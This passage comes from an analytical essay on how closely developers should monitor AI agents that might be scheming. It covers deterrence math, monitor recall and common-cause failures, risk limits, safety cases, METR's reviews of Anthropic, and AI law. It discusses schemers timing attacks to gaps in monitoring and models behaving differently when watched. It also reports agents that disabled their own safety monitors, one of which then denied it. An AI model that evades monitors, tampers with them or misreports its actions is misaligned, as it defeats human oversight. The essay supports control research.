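Deterrence requires L to be more than zero. If the schemer loses nothing by being caught, the formula gives an inspection rate of 125%, which is impossible, so the developer has to rely on preventing harm directly, as it does under the cost rule. A schemer with long-term aims could lose a great deal, because the developer might withdraw every copy of the model, but one that cares only about the outcome of its current task might lose very little.

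Even a large L won't deter a schemer if recall is too low. If the developer inspects everything, deterrence works only if r is at least G ÷ (G + L), which is 20% in the example. At 80% recall, inspecting everything deters a schemer whose gain is up to four times its possible loss. Nobody knows whether a schemer in Deployment C would value influence over its successor at more than four times its possible loss. The developer can reduce G by limiting what the agent can reach, even without knowing what the model fears.

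There is some evidence that models consider monitoring when they reason. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, in a way that undermines what the test is meant to show. But a model could do this to get a better score without fearing any consequence, so we can learn little about L from these cases. OpenAI also looks for such reasoning only in what the model writes down, so it would miss any that the model leaves unwritten.

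### Does it know how closely it is watched?

A schemer acts on what it believes the inspection rate to be. If it thinks the developer inspects 10% of tasks when the developer actually inspects 25%, it will attempt harm every time, and the average cost in the example rises to about $16. If it overestimates the rate, the developer gets deterrence without paying for the extra inspections. In this example, a developer that can't tell what the model believes should inspect every task, for an average cost of at most $5.

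Telling the model about the monitoring may not work, because the model may not believe its instructions. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations, Claude was told that it had no internet access when it did. Models may also learn about monitoring from published reports that are out of date by the time the developer uses the models.

Telling the model that it is monitored could also make monitoring less reliable. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that monitoring can't reliably detect harm, partly on the basis of another group's experiments, in which monitoring was less reliable when agents knew they were being observed. Transformer, a publication about AI, reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning seems less trustworthy when the model suspects it is being watched.

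This is a serious objection to announcing a rate, but how serious depends on how far recall falls. Suppose the developer inspects everything, and the announcement cuts recall from 80% to 40%. The 40% chance of catching an attempt is still above the 20% needed for deterrence, so the schemer doesn't attempt harm and the cost is $1 per task. If the developer had kept quiet, a schemer that believed nobody was watching would have attempted harm every time, and the cost would have been $5 per task. If the announcement cut recall to 15%, deterrence would fail and the cost would be $18 per task.

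Großmann doesn't say how large the drop is, and a drop measured in an experiment might not apply to a developer's own monitor. The developer would have to measure recall again on models given information about the monitoring. The developer can also announce how often it inspects without publishing what its monitors look for.

Großmann's broader claim rests partly on a mathematical result that no procedure can decide, for every sufficiently complex system, whether an action will cause harm. This result rules out a perfect general monitor, but deterrence in this example needs only 20% recall.

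### Can the agent change the monitoring?

The inspection game assumes that the model can't interfere with the inspector. Dresher warned about a similar assumption in 1962, noting that someone might make detection less likely by tampering with the population an inspector samples.

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding work earlier that month. One of them later wrongly denied doing so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them". OpenAI didn't rate the incidents among its most severe, and Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* notes that they didn't lead to a breach of any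 outside service.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company says it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is testing whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or tend to avoid monitoring.

Even accidental gaps in monitoring can undermine deterrence if the inspection rate is set at the minimum needed, with no margin. If monitoring fails on a random tenth of tasks, a 25% inspection rate falls to 22.5%, and the chance of catching an attempt falls from 20% to 18%. A schemer that knows this would attempt harm every time. At a 50% rate, the same gap would not affect deterrence, but no margin helps if a schemer can choose which tasks go unmonitored.

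A developer can treat tampering with the monitor as an attempt in its own right. A schemer that could switch off the monitor and then do harm freely would be deterred only if the chance of somebody noticing the change were at least 20%, assuming it would lose as much if caught as in any other attempt (L = 4). If staff routinely put such changes down to a misunderstanding and restore the monitor, L could be only 0.25, and the chance of noticing would have to be at least 80%.

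Deterrence may have been irrelevant to OpenAI's incidents, since an agent that misreads its instructions as permission has no reason to avoid getting caught. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for its models to disable, which should help whether the agents misread their instructions or were trying to avoid oversight.

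## Fixed safety limits and who should judge the numbers

The cost rule lets a developer accept any risk that would cost more to remove than the harm is worth. Engineers who design chemical plants and railway signals usually first set the largest risk they will tolerate, then add enough protection to bring the risk below it. For AI, the limit might be a maximum yearly chance of catastrophe, and a developer would have to monitor closely enough to meet it.

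A fixed limit is most appealing for the research agent (Deployment C), because nobody has to put a price on a global catastrophe and outsiders can hold the developer to a number it wrote down in advance.

### Limits in safety engineering

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, turns a limit into a requirement on equipment. Take a system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how often accidents would happen without it and compare this with the rate they can tolerate. The gap between the two is the risk reduction the system must provide, which determines its safety integrity level. For systems that have to act no more than about once a year, the levels are:

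| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100-fold |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000-fold |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000-fold |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000-fold |

For systems that work continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 allows one failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and level 4 allows one every 100 million to 1 billion hours.

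British law requires employers to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances. It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

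That test is stricter than the cost rule. Under the cost rule, blocking is worth its extra cost in the running example of the production agent (Deployment B) once the attempt probability passes 0.7%. If a cost has to be three times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, the threshold falls to 0.23%, and if it has to be ten times, to 0.07%. The regulator has not settled on one ratio.

These bands concern the risk to one person, so they don't directly apply to a catastrophe. For an accident that kills 50 people or more, the regulator suggests a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. If the limit tightened in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year for an accident that killed a million people. Other people would extend it differently. Engineering practice doesn't settle what the limit for AI should be, so somebody has to decide.

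AI companies have mostly avoided setting explicit limits on risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Their thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit limit still has an implicit one, set by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or see when it weakens.

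### A thousandfold reduction

Suppose a deployment has a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody monitors it, and the limit is 1 in 100,000. The developer must then reduce the risk a thousandfold, a reduction on the border between safety integrity levels 2 and 3.

A blocking monitor with 96% recall misses 4% of attempts, so it reduces the risk 25-fold, to 1 in 2,500. If the developer adds an equally good monitor whose misses are independent, both miss 0.16% of attempts, which reduces the risk 625-fold, to 1 in 62,500. That still isn't enough. A third independent monitor would bring the reduction to about 15,600-fold.

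But the monitors' misses probably won't be independent. Anthropic built both of the review monitors it described in April on Claude Opus 4.6, so an action that looks innocent to one may well look innocent to the other. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, as when one flood disables both the main pump and the spare. In a simple model, the two monitors share a fraction β of their misses and the rest are independent:

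chance that both miss = β × 4% + ((1 − β) × 4%)²

| Share of misses in common (β) | Chance that both miss | Risk reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.16% | 625-fold |
| 1% | 0.20% | 508-fold |
| 10% | 0.53% | 189-fold |
| 50% | 2.04% | 49-fold |
| 100% | 4% | 25-fold |

Adding more monitors of the same kind doesn't solve this. If 10% of each monitor's misses are common to all of them, even a hundred monitors can't reduce the risk by more than 250-fold.

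Even monitors with different designs can miss the same things, because some harm is hard for anyone to recognise. Suppose 90% of harmful actions are blatant and every monitor catches them, while each monitor misses 40% of the subtle remainder, giving it 96% recall overall. Even if their misses on subtle actions are independent, two monitors together miss 1.6% of all harmful actions, which is about a 62-fold reduction in undetected harmful actions compared with no monitoring. If a schemer took only subtle actions, the reduction would be about sixfold. This matters because a schemer might act when it expects the monitor to fail, whereas a stuck valve doesn't cause the pressure in the reactor to rise.

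Proving that the developer had met the limit would also be hard. By the rule of three, showing that the combined miss rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 realistic harmful attempts with no misses. Anthropic used only 52 actions to test auto mode's recall.

The developer would do better to combine different kinds of protection. If two monitors that share a tenth of their misses give a 189-fold reduction, the developer needs a further 5.3-fold reduction from another kind of protection. For example, it could remove a permission the agent rarely uses, or have staff repeat the most important safety tests without the agent.

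### Where a limit and the cost rule disagree

In Deployment C, the running example, the yearly attempt probability is 2.0%, and an unmonitored attempt raises the likelihood of a catastrophe by one percentage point. The deployment's yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 5,000. Blocking averts 85% of that risk, leaving about 1 in 34,000. Although blocking has the lowest total cost of the three regimes, the remaining risk is still about three times a limit of 1 in 100,000. To meet that limit, the developer would have to find more protection, whatever the price, or stop using an agent for this work.

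That seems a reasonable demand for a catastrophe, but a limit used alone can require too little. Once the developer meets it, nothing obliges it to prevent further harm, even if doing so would be very cheap. The British approach avoids this by also requiring cost comparisons below the limit. A developer could do the same by setting a limit it won't exceed and applying the cost rule to everything beneath it.

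A company should also set one risk limit for everything it does and divide it among its deployments. A hundred deployments that each just meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 could together carry a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. If the limit applied to each deployment separately, the company could meet any limit by splitting its work into smaller pieces.

### Monitoring as if the model were scheming

A limit still requires the developer to estimate how likely an attempt is, and its credence that the model is a schemer is probably the least reliable part of that estimate. The developer could instead monitor the model as though it were a schemer, regardless of audit results, just as a bank can require two people to open its vault without suspecting either of them. This rule also spares the developer arguments about credence, which a weak audit does little to settle.

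With credence set at 100%, the yearly probability of an attempt in the running examples is 11% for the sealed coding assistant (Deployment A), 72% for B and 99% for C. The company was already blocking in B and C, so nothing changes there. In A, 11% is above the 4.2% threshold for review but well below the 70% threshold for blocking, so the company would add review.

So even if the developer assumes the model is a schemer, how closely to monitor it still depends on the stakes. A schemer in Deployment A can't do much damage and therefore doesn't need the strongest monitoring. A developer that also assumed the schemer was certain to make an attempt would end up blocking in A, and would spend $4 million a year where the expected loss without monitoring is about $45,000.

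Even the milder assumption can be expensive. If the true credence is 2%, adding review in A raises the total cost by about $470,000 a year, so a company with a hundred such deployments would waste $47 million a year. Under this assumption, passing an audit also can't lead to lighter monitoring, so the developer has less reason to pay for good audits. The assumption seems sensible where the stakes are high, because the added cost is small compared with the cost of a mistake, but it's harder to defend across many small deployments.

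### When other people bear the harm

The cost rule gives the right answer only if the developer counts everyone's losses. Suppose it counts only a tenth of the harm in Deployment B, because customers and strangers bear the rest. Its stakes are then $200 million instead of $2 billion, and its threshold for blocking rises from 0.7% to 7%. At 2% credence in scheming, the attempt probability can't get that high, so the threat of scheming would never lead this developer to block.

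At the running estimate of 1.4%, the company would choose review, which would save it about $2.8 million a year and cost everyone else about $6.5 million. Even people who care about others could make this choice if they relied on the company's own accounts.

In Deployment C, counting a tenth of the harm raises the threshold only from 0.0047% to 0.047%, still far below the estimated 2.0%. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of a very large catastrophe could be much less than a tenth. The company would stop blocking in C if it counted less than about 0.24% of the harm.

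Some costs push the other way. An incident can drive away customers or interrupt work, as happened when OpenAI paused its training in September. Developers also sometimes give up money for safety. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's reply to a critic. Amodei says the company had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. thezvi agrees that Anthropic's safety measures were expensive, though he thinks circumstances forced the company to act in several cases. However, Amodei chose these examples himself, and the public could see most of them, whereas hardly anyone outside a company would notice if it monitored an internal agent too lightly.

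Developers also have an incentive to report a low probability. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, a developer that estimates the unmonitored risk at 1% needs a thousandfold reduction. If it estimates 0.01%, it needs only a tenfold reduction, which a single monitor can provide. Even without lying, a team that knows what the extra monitoring would cost may find a clean audit a little more convincing than it should. Assuming the model is a schemer removes the incentive to understate the probability of scheming, but the developer could still underestimate the stakes.

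### Acceptable misalignment

A limit on the size of a risk also doesn't settle who should have to bear it. Fairness is one of three conditions proposed by van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*. They argue that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values and change them over time, and partly because nobody can teach a machine all their exceptions. Incidents will therefore keep happening, and the question is when the risk that remains after all safeguards is acceptable. They require it to be:

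- Limited, meaning that there are credible bounds on the harm. Besides likelihood and severity, this depends on how many people the system exposes and how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible, what resources the system has, and whether small harms could add up.
- Justified, meaning that the developer can defend the decision in public. It matters who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. Acceptance by a company or a market isn't enough, since the people affected may have lacked information or alternatives.
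- Modifiable, meaning that people can revise the assessment. They give the example of playground equipment that seemed safe until hotter weather made it burn children.

Deployment A could meet all three conditions fairly easily, but each is hard for Deployment C to meet. Its worst harm is hard to bound, that harm would fall on people who never agreed to the risk, and a revised assessment might come after the next model was already in use.

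These conditions don't specify how much monitoring a developer needs. The requirement to reduce risk as far as reasonably possible resembles the British rule without its numbers. van Lier and colleagues also say that a low probability does not make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. If that holds for every probability, it rules out Deployment C however well the developer monitors it, because no monitor reduces the chance of such harm to zero. A numerical limit at least defines which probabilities are low enough to accept.

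The paper is about robots that keep learning after release, and it leaves systems built on language models to future work. Its method relies on people anticipating what a system can and cannot do, much as they do with animals, and adjusting its surroundings accordingly. This may not work for a model that hides its abilities.

### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues explain that safety cases for advanced AI usually rest on one of three claims: the model lacks dangerous abilities, safeguards would prevent harm even if it had them, or the model is unlikely to attempt harm. Monitoring mainly supports the claim about safeguards.

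Requiring a safety case mainly changes what happens when evidence is missing. Under the cost rule, a developer that doesn't know its monitor's recall enters its best guess and continues, whereas a safety case requires it to find out or stop. Requiring the case during training makes sense because the model's abilities are growing, so an argument that was sound in the first week may be wrong by the tenth.

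A safety case still needs a limit, because without one "acceptable" could mean almost anything. In the thousandfold example, whoever writes the case would have to justify the 1% starting estimate, the 96% recall and the assumption that the monitors fail independently. That is normally the developer, who faces the same temptation to be generous, so someone else has to check the case.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

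METR has done more of this checking than most, and its reviews show that a reviewer can accept an overall risk rating while doubting some of the reasoning behind it. In 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 was low. It thought the model could in theory do a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

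In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR called the risk "very low but not negligible". It found several supporting claims weak without further work. It also worried that the model's ability to recognise tests had undermined the alignment assessment, which had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

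At the time, nobody knew about the January break-in by an early version of this model. METR's remark about public use was still correct, because the break-in happened during a test, but the lack of known incidents was less reassuring than it looked.

In its October 2026 review of the August report, METR concluded that the risk was low, mainly because the models had limited abilities. That reason won't last if models keep improving. Suppose a model's limited abilities mean that only 1 in 100 attempts would succeed, and monitoring stops three quarters of those. Together they reduce the risk 400-fold. If the next model would succeed half the time, the same monitoring gives only an eightfold reduction. To get back to 400-fold, the monitoring would have to stop 99.5% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. A developer in this position should improve its monitoring before the new model arrives.

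Jurkovic and colleagues describe that review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. The reviewers say they changed minor wording and some of their methodology, but none of their conclusions. Because Anthropic could have vetoed the review, an unfavourable one might never have appeared.

Anthropic provided much more private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Fixed limits are vulnerable to this kind of dispute because they protect people only if someone can tell when a model has crossed them.

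Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on a related METR report about the company's pace of development. He says Anthropic "redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and he accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.

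METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release. Deployments B and C could both begin months before a release, or involve a model the company never releases.

### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company hardware, office space and internal systems, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso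 de empleado* (2026). These terms are much better than those of the October review.

The six evaluators appear fairly independent of Anthropic financially. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires, among other things, that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially. They also work separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

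The arrangement's weaker point is that METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners or dismiss them. An evaluator that could lose its access has some reason to be lenient, even if it never is. CNA reports that experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers.

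Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance, could commission a review without management choosing the reviewer. thezvi notes that the Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report and hadn't used it.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a monitoring decision is a smaller job. Six people could measure how much of each important deployment has a record of review, test the monitors on harmful actions the company hasn't seen, and ask whether staff chose the probability before or after they knew what monitoring would cost.

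### What the law requires

The main AI laws in force in the EU and California mostly require developers to have a policy. None of them sets a level of monitoring, such as a minimum coverage or recall, or specifies when a developer must block actions. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers of the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework that meets certain criteria. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use.

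Article 9(5) of the AI Act comes closer to setting a limit. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues point out that the article doesn't fully explain how to judge this. These duties don't apply yet. The White House accord on superintelligence, which Anthropic has signed, is voluntary.

SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. In Deployment B, blocking costs $3.5 million a year more than review. A developer that promised blocking but used review would save more than the largest single fine, though it could face several fines and bad publicity. If it had promised only "appropriate" monitoring, it might not have violated anything, so the law gives developers a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, complains that the compliance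 framework Anthropic wrote alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on internal deployments. thezvi reports that Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility.
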